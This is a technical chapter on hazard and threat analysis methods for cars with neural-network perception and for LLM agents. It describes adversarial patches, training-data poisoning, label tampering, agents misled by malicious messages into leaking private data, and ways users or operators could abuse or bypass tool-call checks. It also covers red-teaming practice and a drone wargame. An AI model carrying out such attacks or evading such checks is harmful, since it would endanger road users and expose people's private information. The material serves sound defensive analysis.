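The alternative is to start from losses and work backwards to the conditions and commands that could cause them, as STPA-Sec does. An analyst who begins with L2 and asks how people in the car could be hurt has a fair chance of thinking of the robber, while one who begins with ATLAS probably won't. Starting from losses should find more hazards than starting from a catalogue when the system is new, when the danger depends on the system's surroundings, or when the harm comes from several parts that each work correctly. It also keeps the team from spending weeks on attacks that can't hurt anyone.

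Starting from attacks should find more hazards when the danger lies in how engineers built the learned component. A safety engineer who works backwards from a missed pedestrian will probably reach "the camera network fails" and may stop there. Tracing the failure further, to a contractor's labels or a file downloaded before training, takes some knowledge of machine learning, and almost nobody would arrive at the car's owner secretly copying the model. Catalogues supply that knowledge to teams that lack it. When one component changes, the team can also go through the relevant entries without repeating the analysis of the whole car.

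There is little direct evidence about which approach finds more. The drone wargame described earlier is suggestive because the defenders knew nearly all the hazards and still missed about half of the attacks. But nobody tested whether a catalogue would have included the attacks they missed, and it could not have included any that depended on the base's layout.

For the braking example, it makes sense to start with losses and hazards and then use a catalogue of attacks to look for causes. Mismatches between the hazards and the attacks deserve the most attention. An attack that leads to no hazard may be irrelevant, or it may reveal a hazard that the team has missed. A hazard with no matching attack may be hard to cause on purpose, but the team should first check whether the catalogue covers that part of the car. ATLAS, for example, covers attacks on AI, so a team that relied on it alone could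 easily miss attacks on the radar.

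## Adding threats to hazard tables: SAHARA, FMVEA and CHASSIS

A catalogue of attacks lists many ways to cause H1, but a HARA has no scale for how easy an attack is. Between 2012 and 2015, researchers published three methods that each extend a familiar engineering technique to analyse failures and attacks together. SAHARA extends HARA, FMVEA extends FMEA (a table of the ways each component can fail), and CHASSIS extends use cases, which software engineers use to describe what people do with a system. The researchers designed these methods for ordinary electronics and software, so some of the scales fit the camera network badly.

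### SAHARA

*SAHARA* (Macher, Sporer and colleagues, 2015) combined HARA with the six STRIDE threats. Analysts consider all six for each part of the system, then rate each threat on three scales.

| Rating | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Resources the attack needs | 0: nothing, or everyday objects | 3: advanced tools, such as a debugger |
| Know-how the attack needs | 0: none | 2: detailed knowledge of how the system works inside |
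| Criticality of the result | 0: no effect on security | 3: possible danger to life |

The ratings determine a security level from 0 to 4. A criticality of 0 always gives level 0. In nearly all other cases, the level equals the criticality plus 2, minus the ratings for resources and know-how, limited to the 0 to 4 range. The level helps the team decide how many countermeasures to consider. Threats with a criticality of 3 also go into the HARA, where safety engineers rate them as they would a malfunction, while the rest stay with the security team.

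The following row for H1 uses invented ratings.

| Part | Threat | Resources | Know-how | Criticality | Security level | Passes into HARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network | Tampering: a pattern on a jacket hides the wearer | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Yes |

These ratings describe the person who designs the pattern. That person needs a copy of the network, a computer to run it on and good knowledge of machine learning. Once someone sells the jacket, a buyer needs neither tools nor knowledge, so both ratings fall to 0 and the security level rises from 1 to 4, although the car is the same. The team should therefore rate the easiest version of the attack that is likely to appear while the car is on the road.

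STRIDE also fits this attack awkwardly. Tampering means changing data without permission, but the wearer of the jacket changes nothing inside the car, and the camera records the scene correctly. The scales also don't measure how often an attack works, so the row would be the same if attacks on the camera succeeded 1% of the time instead of 30%.

Passing the threat into the HARA adds the jacket to the safety engineers' list of causes, so they must write requirements that cover it. It doesn't add a hazard, since H1 is already there, or change H1's ASIL, which doesn't depend on how easy the attack is.

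In *Comparison of Safety and Security analysis techniques*, Cioroaica, Kar and Sorokos applied SAHARA to a platoon, a line of vehicles that drive close together and copy the leader's speed. They found SAHARA's risk rating sophisticated but saw no clear guidance on how to look for risks. A catalogue of attacks can supply some of that guidance.

### FMVEA

The US Department of Defense developed failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in the 1950s to make military equipment more reliable. Engineers divide a system into components and record in a table how each could fail, why, and what would happen. *Security Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, by Schmittner, Gruber and colleagues, added vulnerabilities and attacks to the table to create FMVEA.

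FMVEA treats an attack much like a failure. A vulnerability replaces the failure cause, and a threat mode, which is one of the six STRIDE categories, replaces the failure mode. Analysts also record a threat agent, the person who exploits the vulnerability, because a vulnerability that nobody exploits has no effect. They list a component's failure modes and threat modes separately, then work out the effects and causes of both together.

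The attack probability is the sum of four ratings, each from 1 to 3:

- motivation, from someone who attacks whatever is easy to someone for whom this system is the main target
- capabilities, meaning the attacker's knowledge and money
- reachability, from no network connection to a public network
- unusualness, from restricted components to standard ones that many attackers know

The first two describe the attacker and the last two the system. The total runs from 4 to 12.

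Schmittner and colleagues tried the method on a measuring device in an engine test stand. They gave an insider 3 for motivation and 1 for capabilities, and a hacker 1 for motivation and 2 for capabilities. For reachability and unusualness together, the device's mobile connection scored 5 and its internal connection 4. Adding these scores gives 9 for an insider who impersonates the device over the mobile network, but only 8 over the internal connection, which the insider can easily access. The internal connection scores lower because reachability depends on the type of network, regardless of where the attacker is.

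The table below shows an FMVEA row for H1, written as a column, next to an ordinary failure of the same component. All entries except the hacker's two ratings are invented.

| Column | Failure | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Cause or vulnerability | Low sun dazzles the camera | The network reacts to patterns that a person would ignore |
| Threat agent | None | Hacker |
| Mode | No detection | Tampering |
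| Effect on the component | Reports an empty road | Reports an empty road |
| System status | Driving in town | Driving in town |
| Effect on the system | H1 if the radar also misses | H1 if the radar also misses |
| Severity | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| Likelihood | The camera misses one pedestrian in 1,000, from all causes | Motivation 1, capabilities 2, reachability 1, unusualness 1: total 5 |

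A total of 5 is almost the lowest possible score, mainly because of the reachability rating. Reachability gets a 1 because the camera's view of the road involves no communications network, but any pedestrian can put a pattern in front of the lens. If the team reads reachability as access to the component's input, the rating becomes 3 and the total 7. The unusualness rating is also doubtful. The carmaker's neural network is proprietary, which suggests a 1, but an attacker can practise on a copy and may not need to know the original.

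The two likelihoods are also in different units. Schmittner and colleagues acknowledge that they have not calibrated attack probability against failure probability, so nobody can tell whether a 5 is more or less likely than one in 1,000. They considered using honeypots, which are decoy systems that record attacks. Three decoys of industrial equipment run by the security company Trend Micro attracted 39 attacks in 28 days. Schmittner and colleagues thought such counts could indicate the size of the threat but were not yet good enough for calculation. Honeypots would help even less with the jacket, because a decoy server would not record an attack in the street.

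Like FMEA, FMVEA considers only one cause at a time, which matters a great deal for H1. In the invented figures, 100 attacks on the camera alone lead to 0.03 cases of H1, and 100 on the radar alone lead to 0.02. But 100 attacks that each targeted both sensors would lead to six cases, 120 times as many as the two rows combined. Attack-fault trees can show such combinations.

The restriction also makes preparatory attacks look harmless. In the test stand example, Schmittner and colleagues rate the theft of login details "insignificant" because it does no immediate damage, although they note that an intruder could use the details for further attacks. By the same rule, the theft of the camera model would get the lowest severity.

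Armato, Khatun and Fischer (2026), engineers at Bosch, object that FMVEA leaves the links between failures and attacks to expert judgement. They try to quantify these links in *An Integrated Failure and Threat Mode and Effect Analysis (FTMEA) Framework*. They start from the usual FMEA score, which multiplies ratings from 1 to 10 for occurrence, severity and detection. They then adjust the occurrence and detection ratings for how safety measures affect security and how security measures affect safety, on a scale from −1 (harmful) to 1 (helpful). For example, a security measure with an influence of 0.5 would reduce an occurrence rating of 6 to 3, and one with an influence of −0.5 would raise it to 9.

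Their case study is a register in a sensor chip, where engineers can trace which circuits a fault and an attack have in common. Tracing circuits is a better basis than opinion, but it probably won't transfer to the camera network. Nearly every input to a neural network can affect nearly every output, so engineers can learn little from shared connections about whether low sun and a printed pattern expose the same weakness. The team would have to test the network against both.

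### CHASSIS

Raspotnig, Karpati and Katta (2012), in *A Combined Process for Elicitation and Analysis of Safety and Security Requirements*, introduced CHASSIS (Combined Harm Assessment of Safety and Security for Information Systems), which relies more on diagrams and discussion than on scores. A use case describes what a person does with the system, and a misuse case describes how an accident or an attacker could disrupt that use. A sequence diagram shows the messages between people and components in chronological order.

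Torkildson, Li and colleagues (2018) set out the method's eight steps, in three stages, in *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat*. In steps 1 to 3, the team describes normal operation with use cases and sequence diagrams. In step 4, it applies guidewords such as "no", "late" and "other" to each use case to think of misuse cases. The guidewords come from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), an older safety technique. The team writes out the misuse cases in full in step 5 and draws how each would unfold in step 6, using one type of diagram for failures and another for attacks. In step 7 it summarises the results in a table, and in step 8 it turns them into requirements.

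In *Combined Assessment of Software Safety and Security Requirements*, Raspotnig, Karpati and Opdahl (2018) tried CHASSIS at two small or medium-sized suppliers of air traffic systems. Their *Addendum* to the article describes the session at a supplier of radio systems, which involved two engineers with 25 and 15 years' experience in IT. Both knew safety assessment well, but neither had used HAZOP in practice or had much experience of security assessment.

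The engineers started with the use case of an air traffic controller transmitting a radio message. With the guideword "no", they found three accidental misuse cases in about 17 minutes: communication failure, interference and double transmission. They examined the last more closely. If the controller and a flight crew press their transmit buttons at the same time, the crew may miss a safety instruction without the controller knowing. The summary table has columns for the item, parameter, guideword, consequence, cause, hazard and recommendation. Under "hazard", the engineers entered two aircraft on a collision course and an aircraft flying towards an obstacle. One recommendation was that another crew who heard the double transmission should warn the people involved. The safety part took a little over an hour.

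For security, the engineers used the guideword "other" and imagined themselves as attackers. One of the three misuse cases they found was an outsider who regularly causes double transmissions. They had just analysed the same event as an accident, so they could reuse what they knew about its consequences. But the remedy for the accident may not work against an attack, since an outsider can repeat the interference as often as the crews report it.

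Raspotnig and colleagues concluded that CHASSIS is easy to use but needs more detailed guidelines. Its ease of use depends on having a good facilitator. In these sessions the facilitators were the researchers themselves, who had invented the method and prepared the diagrams. One engineer still had trouble drawing a sequence diagram because he didn't know that time runs down the page. The group also skipped the written security misuse case for lack of time.

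In the braking example, the team could begin with the use case "brake for a pedestrian" and the guideword "no". Low sun would give an accidental misuse case, and the patterned jacket would give a deliberate one. A sequence diagram would show that H1 occurs only if neither the camera nor the radar reports the pedestrian, a combination that a single FMVEA row handles poorly. The diagram would not explain why the network missed the pedestrian, because it shows only the messages between components. CHASSIS is more useful for analysing the people and steps around the network. Applied to "label footage for the next update", the guideword "other" leads to a worker at the contractor who enters false labels.

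### Comparisons of the methods

*A Case Study of FMVEA and CHASSIS* (Schmittner, Ma and colleagues, 2015) compared the two methods on an automotive system. The criteria included how much detail each method needs, whether repeated analyses give similar results, and how well each method handles a changing context. Torkildson and colleagues report that CHASSIS could start when little of the design existed and could include risks outside the system model. FMVEA needed at least a list of components and their connections, but it was better suited to rating risks and depended less on who carried it out. This was a single case study, and Schmittner had helped invent FMVEA.

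Torkildson and colleagues then tried FMVEA and CHASSIS, together with STPA and STPA-Sec, on a three-metre model of an autonomous cargo ship called Revolt. The model was still remotely operated and lacked the sensors to track other vessels. The researchers did the analyses themselves, starting with FMVEA and ending with CHASSIS. With FMVEA, they mainly found hazards in single components, such as a lost connection. With STPA, they found more hazards that arose from interactions between components or people, such as setting a route while the dock is busy with other ships. CHASSIS was good for finding steps done in the wrong order, such as an operator acting before completing the safety and security procedures.

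FMVEA took 55 hours, CHASSIS 82.5, and STPA with STPA-Sec 105. The difference partly reflects what the researchers counted. The STPA total includes 23 hours of identifying mitigations, which has no entry under FMVEA, and without those hours it falls to 82. The FMVEA analysis also covered only the boat's embedded computer. The researchers applied the methods in a fixed order, which may have helped the later ones because the researchers knew the boat better each time. They also acknowledge that their lists of hazards may be incomplete. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that the methods find different kinds of hazard, but weak evidence of how long each one takes.

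Researchers disagree about which methods would give two teams the same results. Torkildson and colleagues expect FMVEA and STPA to be more repeatable than CHASSIS. Cioroaica and colleagues agree about FMVEA but think STPA-Sec results would probably vary most. Neither group had separate teams repeat an analysis, so both views are opinions. Teams that fill in the same columns may also score them differently, as with the two readings of "reachability".

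In *Cybersafety Approach to Cybersecurity Analysis and Mitigation for Mobility-as-a-Service*, Lee and Madnick (2021) compared CHASSIS with their own STPA-based method on over-the-air updates for a fleet of self-driving cars. Their method found additional hazards, especially in how organisations interact, such as a software supplier delivering a fix too late or the control centre not installing it. The comparison would have been more convincing if an independent team had done it. Lee and Madnick still recommend CHASSIS as a supplement for tracking information through its life cycle, which would suit the camera's training data.

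None of these comparisons tested the methods on a learned component. Torkildson and colleagues judged that none of the three methods they compared would be sufficient for a system that learns, and called for continuous verification as the system learns.

### A joint HARA and TARA for neural networks

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) starts from the weaknesses of neural networks instead. Its workflow runs HARA and TARA side by side for the camera perception of a car that drives itself at least part of the time. The analysts define the system once, then list its functions for HARA and its assets for TARA. They identify hazards and threats, rate each using the scales of the relevant standard, and compare the resulting safety and security goals.

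Pavlitska and colleagues apply this to five limitations: poor performance in unfamiliar situations, heavy computing demands, decisions that are hard to explain, physically implausible outputs, and lack of robustness. The last covers adversarial examples and, in their TARA, poisoning.

| Threat under "lack of robustness" | Feasibility | Risk | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone places a crafted object in the scene | Medium: needs physical access | High | Robust training, detection |
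| Someone uploads manipulated images to the training data | High: "easy injection" | High | Monitoring the integrity of the dataset |
| A sticker makes the network see a vehicle as empty road | Medium: needs physical proximity | High | Physical robustness, training on adversarial examples |

The workflow is useful because it makes the team consider both accidents and attacks for every weakness. Unfamiliar objects, for instance, appear both as a hazard and as something an attacker could put in the road. The ratings are harder to defend, because Pavlitska and colleagues say they based them on their own judgement, without incident data or a wider panel of experts.

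The poisoning rating is the least well supported. Whether injection is easy depends on who can add images, but the analysis leaves out the training pipeline on the grounds that the network's limitations don't directly affect it. A carmaker that collects images from the public internet might reasonably choose "high". In the braking example, few people can change labels, so "low" or "medium" may be fairer until the team has checked those people's access.

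A "medium" rating is easier to justify for the physical attacks, because the attacker has to come near the car. But proximity is only part of the difficulty. A sticker that works from one angle in a laboratory is much less dangerous than one that works at 50 km/h in rain, and the table contains no success rates to distinguish them.

The HARA rates adversarial inputs C3, the hardest to control, because a car at automation level 4 or above cannot fall back on a driver. Yet the workflow also covers level 3, where a driver may still take over. The HARA rates false obstacles C2 because the driver may be able to regain control, but Borg and colleagues found ghost braking far harder to control than a missed pedestrian. A team working on H2 should therefore do its own rating.

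The rating for implausible objects is also somewhat circular. Pavlitska and colleagues rate the feasibility of this attack as low because it is "detectable if monitored", and then propose plausibility checks as the treatment. The team should rate the car first without the monitor and then with it. Otherwise the rating includes the benefit of a monitor that nobody has built yet.

*Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434* (2024) goes further and rates both failures and attacks in one risk matrix, using an automatic emergency braking system as its case. It adds controllability to the rating of attacks, which makes sense for H2 because a driver may have no time to respond to forged braking. For severity, it takes the highest of TARA's four impact ratings. Because one of these is privacy, stolen camera footage could score as high as an injury, so the team should keep the four ratings visible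 beside the combined rating.

### Choosing a method

Whether a team can start with FMVEA or CHASSIS depends largely on which documents it already has. Cioroaica and colleagues say that FMVEA can start first because it needs so little material, while Torkildson and colleagues say that CHASSIS can. They can both be right, because a team adapting an existing car has a list of components for FMVEA from the beginning, while a team inventing a new function can write a use case for CHASSIS before it has chosen any components.

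| Method | Design stage | Detail the team needs | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHASSIS | Requirements, before engineers fix the design | Use cases and the order of events | A facilitator, safety and security experts, and people who know the work; some skill with diagrams |
| SAHARA | System design, alongside the HARA | A list of functions | Safety engineers with some help from security |
| FMVEA | System design, once components exist | Components and their connections | Engineers who know FMEA, and someone who can describe attackers |
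| Joint HARA and TARA | Concept phase, with later revisions | A shared description of the system, including the training pipeline | Safety, security and machine learning specialists |

A small team with a finished HARA and little time should probably choose SAHARA, since it adds only a few columns. If the team does not yet know who would attack the system or why, a CHASSIS workshop is more useful than scoring threats. FMVEA is best for working through many ordinary components, such as the radar's connectors and the update server. Torkildson and colleagues also suggest combining methods, using CHASSIS or STPA to find hazards and FMVEA to rank some of them.

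The joint HARA and TARA is the most natural main record for the braking example, because carmakers already use both procedures. The team could add a CHASSIS workshop on labelling and updates, where people matter more than components. Every row for the camera network should also include the model version, the attack's success rate in tests, and whatever else has to fail before H1 occurs. If nobody has measured the success rate, the team should leave that cell blank and order a test.

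## Applying STPA-Sec to learned components and AI agents

SAHARA and FMVEA start from a list of functions or components, which suits a team that wants to know what happens when one fails or is attacked. They are less useful when every component works correctly and someone is still hurt. In STPA-Sec, the security version of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the team starts from losses, identifies the commands that could cause them, and looks for attacks last.

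Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, introduced the method for teams of security, operations and domain experts. They wanted analysts to study the structure that let the system become vulnerable, instead of treating the threat as the immediate cause of a loss. In the braking example, this means spending less time on who might forge a message to the brakes and more on why the brakes would act on an unauthenticated message. Analysts have since applied STPA-Sec to gas turbines, drones, mining machinery and medical devices.

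### One command from loss to constraint

The first step is to list losses and hazards. The scope sheet for the braking example already does this. H1 is failing to brake for a pedestrian, and H2 is braking hard for no reason.

Next the team draws the control structure, a diagram showing who or what gives commands, what they control, and what feedback they receive. The brake controller commands the brakes, the camera network and radar supply feedback about the road, and the driver can intervene with the pedals. Every controller acts on an internal model of the thing it controls, which STPA calls its process model. The brake controller's process model represents only whether there is a pedestrian ahead.

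The team then considers four ways each command could lead to a hazard and lists the unsafe control actions it finds. For the command "brake hard", the list might look like this.

| What goes wrong with the command | In the braking example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it | A pedestrian is in the car's path and the car drives on | H1 |
| The controller gives it at the wrong moment | The car brakes hard on an empty road | H2 |
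| The controller gives it too late | The car brakes half a second late, which at 50 km/h is 7 metres | H1 |
| The controller stops too soon or holds on too long | The car releases the brakes with the pedestrian still in front, or stands in moving traffic after the pedestrian has gone | H1 or H2 |

So far the analysis is the same for accidents and attacks. It differs in the next step, when the team searches the control loop for scenarios that could produce each unsafe control action. In all the scenarios below, the car keeps driving towards a pedestrian. STPA also covers cases like those in the last two rows, where the controller gives the right command but the car fails to carry it out.

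| Place in the loop | Accident | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Low sun dazzles the camera, and the radar misses the pedestrian too | Someone hides a pedestrian from the camera with a printed pattern and interferes with the radar |
| Controller | A software error makes the controller discard genuine detections | Someone with workshop access installs software that discards them |
| Path of the command | Electrical noise garbles the message to the brakes | A device on the car's network blocks the message |
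| Brakes | Fluid leaks | Someone tampers with them |

Finally, the team inverts each scenario to get a constraint, a rule the design has to enforce. For the feedback row, the constraint might require the car to slow down and warn the driver whenever the camera image becomes unusable. This rule covers low sun, mud on the lens and a stranger shining a light at it, without the team having to guess which is most likely. But it doesn't help with the printed pattern, because the image is still clear and only the network's interpretation of it is wrong.

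### When the process model comes from data

In an ordinary controller, an engineer wrote the rule that turns sensor readings into a picture of the world, and a reviewer can read that rule and look for inputs that break it. An analyst who traces a missed pedestrian back to the camera network can conclude only that the network was wrong, because nobody wrote its rule and there is nothing to review. The analyst should next examine the process that produced the network.

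Parada's MIT master's thesis, *A Systems Theory Approach to Cybersecuring a Supervised Machine Learning System* (2023), applies STPA-Sec to models that learn from labelled examples, as the camera network does. Such models can have billions of parameters, which makes their decisions hard to explain by inspecting the model. Parada argues that this is a reason to study how the parts of the whole system interact. Parada aims to give general recommendations for supervised learning, so a carmaker would still have to add its own labelling contractor, update server and staff to the diagram.

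*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. Only two modelled how people develop the system as well as how it operates, and both were among the five that covered security as well as safety. The other 29 could identify a network that misses pedestrians as a danger, but their diagrams did not include the person who mislabelled the footage.

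Qi and colleagues propose an extension, DeepSTPA, which models data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment as control loops, each with its own commands and feedback. They apply it to an emergency braking system whose controller learned by trial and error in simulation, with rewards for good actions. One unsafe control action they find is a developer writing an incomplete reward function. For instance, a reward that penalised collisions but not needless braking could produce a car that brakes unnecessarily, which is H2. They treat this as human error, but someone with access to the training code could introduce the same flaw on purpose.

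DeepSTPA also divides the network into layers and lists faults inside them, such as a filter that covers too large a patch of the image. This half of the proposal is less convincing because the safety requirements it produces, such as adding variety to the training data, are things a competent machine learning engineer would do anyway. Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as finding hazards "comprehensively" and ordinary STPA as finding them "partially", but they don't report how many hazards each method found or how many hours each took. They concede that DeepSTPA takes more time and is harder to use.

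The development loops are worth borrowing without the layers. In the braking example they would include at least three decisions.

| Decision | Who makes it | Feedback they rely on | How it could lead to H1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a batch of labels | Machine learning team | Spot checks | The labels mark people with umbrellas as empty road |
| Release a new version | Release manager | Test scores | The version misses people with umbrellas |
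| Install the version | The car | The update's digital signature | Someone altered the version before the manufacturer signed it |

Examining feedback as well as commands can reveal a problem that could easily be overlooked in a list of attacks. Suppose the contractor that labels the training footage also labels the test footage. If a worker there marks people with umbrellas as empty road in both, the new network will miss those people and the test will count each miss as a correct answer. The release manager then bases a sensible decision on a falsely high score. A suitable constraint is to have different people label the test footage, which would also expose errors by an honest contractor who had misread the instructions.

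### What the control diagram leaves out

An STPA-Sec analysis can only find what is on its diagram, which shows how the system is controlled. The method is poorly suited to L4, the disclosure of private camera footage, because footage travels from customers' cars to the manufacturer, outside the braking loop. An analyst who follows commands and feedback around that loop has no reason to notice that the connection to the manufacturer is unencrypted.

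This gap partly reflects the aims of the method's inventors. Leveson (2020) argues for a single definition covering safety and security, and wants security specialists to look beyond protecting information and keeping intruders out. That is reasonable for a brake controller, but a company that collects video of strangers also has to protect information.

*Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu, Wagner and Luo, 2020) keeps the four main steps but changes the diagram. In STPA-DFSec, the boxes are functions that process data, for example by encrypting or transmitting it, and the arrows are the data. Analysts consider what happens if a function doesn't run, runs under improper conditions or runs at the wrong time. They then look for causes in the function itself, its inputs, the way other functions call it, the computing resources it needs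 and the links it uses.

Yu and colleagues tried both STPA-Sec and a data-flow version of it on a system that lets drivers unlock a car with a smartphone. The data-flow analysis produced a counterpart to every STPA-Sec scenario, as well as extra ones. In one of these, an attacker keeps a processor so busy that a function finishes too late. STPA-Sec gave more detail about when a problem would matter to the user, because several commands can rely on the same function. The same people did both analyses, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge may have affected the results.

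Their STPA-Sec analysis did find one leak of sensitive information, when the door controller registers with the server. They were looking for leaks because they had listed them among the vulnerabilities at the start. Part of the remedy therefore takes no extra work, since a team that lists L4 among its losses, as the scope sheet does, has a reason to ask about it at every later step.

Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019), in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, returned to the model cargo ship from their earlier comparison and added five security techniques to STPA-Sec, one at a time. A data-flow diagram revealed five more threats, most of which concerned missing encryption between components. Misuse cases revealed two, attack trees and business process diagrams revealed one each, and a language for modelling social interactions revealed none.

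Torkildson and colleagues made that diagram by converting the control structure piece by piece. Yu and colleagues object that a diagram made this way omits whatever the control structure left out. Torkildson and colleagues' next experiment supports the objection. When they did the security analysis before the safety analysis and drew data flows freely, they added elements such as a 4G connection that have no direct part in steering the boat. They concluded that starting with security reveals more safety risks. The evidence is thin, since they already knew the boat from the earlier study and their new findings were a list of connections that need encryption. The experiment does support drawing the data flows separately.

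A control diagram can also be too abstract. *STPA-SafeSec* (Friedberg, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2017) combines STPA and STPA-Sec in one framework for systems such as power grids. According to Yu and colleagues, it adds security constraints and maps the abstract control structure onto real components. The mapping matters for H1 because the control diagram shows separate arrows from the camera and radar to the brake controller, even if both connections run through the same network switch. In that case, one compromised switch could cut off both sensors, and the car would lose the protection of having two.

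### A calendar agent, from losses to rules

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools, such as by searching files or sending email. Each use of a tool is a command, so STPA applies naturally. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar with three tools, which list events, update an event and send an email.

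The paper's example of harm involves no attacker. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent's email to colleagues reveals the reason. No tool malfunctions, and each step is something the user might want.

Doshi and colleagues begin with the people affected, who are the user and the other people invited to events. They write down what each group values and turn it round to get a loss. Users value privacy, so one loss is the disclosure of private information. The other attendees value prompt news, so another loss is a delay in hearing about changes. The team then works out which behaviour of the agent could cause each loss and decides which losses are important enough to address. This produces two requirements:

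- Notification emails contain only essential details of the event, and no private information unless the user explicitly authorises it.
- Whenever the agent changes an event, it promptly notifies all the other attendees.

A program can't check the first requirement as it stands, because someone has to judge what counts as private. Another language model could make that judgement, but it might fail to infer what an appointment title implies. Doshi and colleagues therefore replace both requirements with specifications that a program can check. The first specification makes all details of an event private to people who aren't attending it, and anything derived from those details is at least as restricted. An email must leave out anything its recipient isn't allowed to see. Colleagues aren't attending the medical appointment, so nothing derived from its details may reach them, and no software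 has to identify the appointment as medical. The second specification requires each update to be directly followed by one email to every attendee.

The translation loses part of the original requirement. If the user writes the reason for a change into the description of a shared meeting, the first specification allows colleagues attending the meeting to read it, although the original requirement would not.

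Doshi and colleagues then sort possible actions into four groups, according to how strictly the system should enforce them.

| Enforcement | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | The system always refuses | Private data going into an email |
| Mustlist | The system insists | One email to each attendee after an update |
| Allowlist | The system permits it without asking | The first notification to each attendee after an update |
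| Confirmation | The system asks the user | Including private information in an email |

The groups can conflict. Doshi and colleagues mention a cautious rule that blocks all email once the agent has listed the user's events. But the agent has to list events to find a clash, and the mustlist then requires it to send emails, so it could never finish the job under both rules. They also suggest hiding unrelated events from the agent before it writes the email, which is more flexible and would satisfy both rules.

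A separate program would have to enforce all this by intercepting each tool call before it takes effect, because an agent misled by a malicious message can't be relied on to enforce the rules itself. The program needs information about which data is private and which tools can send it outside. Doshi and colleagues propose extending the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, so that every tool must carry labels for its capabilities, the confidentiality of its data and how far to trust its output. Labels on a company's own tools are probably reliable, but an attacker could publish a tool on an open marketplace and label it harmless.

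To test the idea, Doshi and colleagues described the agent, its tools and the labels in Alloy, a language for logical models. Software searched every sequence of steps up to a fixed limit. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, move it and notify the participants. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent and leave the agent able to work. However, the search covered only sequences within the limit, and the result depends on the labels being right and every tool call being checked.

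Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that intercepts tool calls. They left trials with real tools for later, including tests of whether users would tire of confirmation requests and approve them unread. The calendar agent example shows how to derive a checkable rule from a loss, but there is no measurement yet of how much harm such rules prevent.

### When the user is the attacker

The confirmation group depends on the user wanting to prevent the loss. That is true of the medical appointment, but an assistant with access to a manager's calendar could tell the agent to send the manager's private appointments to a journalist, then approve the action when the system asks for confirmation.

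A malicious user can exploit the mustlist. Suppose someone moves a meeting with 200 attendees 50 times in an afternoon. To comply with the mustlist, the agent has to send 10,000 emails, and the allowlist permits them all without confirmation because each is the first notification after an update.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) reports that most AI experts fail to consider insiders. STPA-Sec can cover insiders if the team models the user as a controller whose commands can also be unsafe. For example, "Update the event" is unsafe if the user gives it repeatedly to harass people. A daily limit on updates would address this. The person whom a disclosure of private information would harm should be the one to confirm it, so the confirmation request should go to the manager, not the assistant.

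These controls work only if someone other than the user runs the checking program. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, point out that developers of openly released models face attackers with full access to the model and can't fix a weakness after release. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer can also leave out the checks. Any remaining protection then has to be in the systems that receive the agent's actions, such as the mail server that refuses 10,000 messages.

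### Red teams that attack only the model

A red team is a group that plays the attacker to find weaknesses. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers about red teaming AI and 69 about red teaming ordinary computer systems. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component. None reported the usual preparatory stages, such as agreeing on the terms of the exercise or scanning the system for weak points, and none reported breaking in through ordinary software. The papers on ordinary systems covered more stages, but none described an attack on an AI component.

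Attackers have no reason to follow this division. In the braking example, an AI red team might spend months on patterns that cause errors in the camera network while the update server has a guessable password. Majumdar and colleagues raise a similar concern and propose red teaming at two levels, one for the model and one for the whole system from conception to retirement. At the earliest stage, the red team would ask whether the product needs AI at all.

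Published papers are an imperfect guide to practice, because researchers tend to write up what is new and leave out routine work. A company's red team may well scan the servers without publishing the results. Sinha and colleagues describe the opposing case for specialisation, that AI differs in kind from other software and that making AI testing follow cybersecurity practices could hold it back while the field is changing fast. They reply that components that are secure on their own can be insecure together, and that a system with insecure components can be secure if the right controls surround them. Specialists can still study individual components, as long as someone tests the whole system.

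The drone wargame was an attempt to red-team the whole system. Walsh and colleagues cite criticism from Sinha's group as a reason for the exercise. They work at the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, as do some of Sinha's group. A single operator supervised the swarm through an AI agent. The defenders (Blue team) used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose protective measures. The attackers (Red team) used a modified version in which they chose the losses they wanted to cause.

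Red didn't know Blue's design, but it worked out five functions any such swarm needs, such as avoiding obstacles and recognising what to report. Blue's design included all five. Red then preferred attacks that would work however Blue had implemented these functions, so keeping the design secret seems to have given Blue little protection.

Three of the attacks aimed to cause the same unsafe control action, a drone failing to raise the alarm about an unidentified person. The first, a disguise as friendly troops, failed because Blue had planned a separate way to identify its own people. The second, a distraction, succeeded in drawing the drone away from its route. The drone was investigating something ambiguous, as its designers intended, and Blue had no measure against this attack. The third used a printed pattern, and its outcome was recorded as "Practical red teaming required" because nobody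 could determine on paper whether Blue's measures would work.

Blue did not anticipate 11 of Red's 21 attacks, and 10 succeeded at least in part. All but one of the 21 were relevant to the system. Walsh and colleagues list 20 attacks by name, and only about a quarter are clearly aimed at the vision or language model. The others include jamming radio signals, draining batteries and swamping the operator with alerts. A red team that attacked only the models would have missed most of these.

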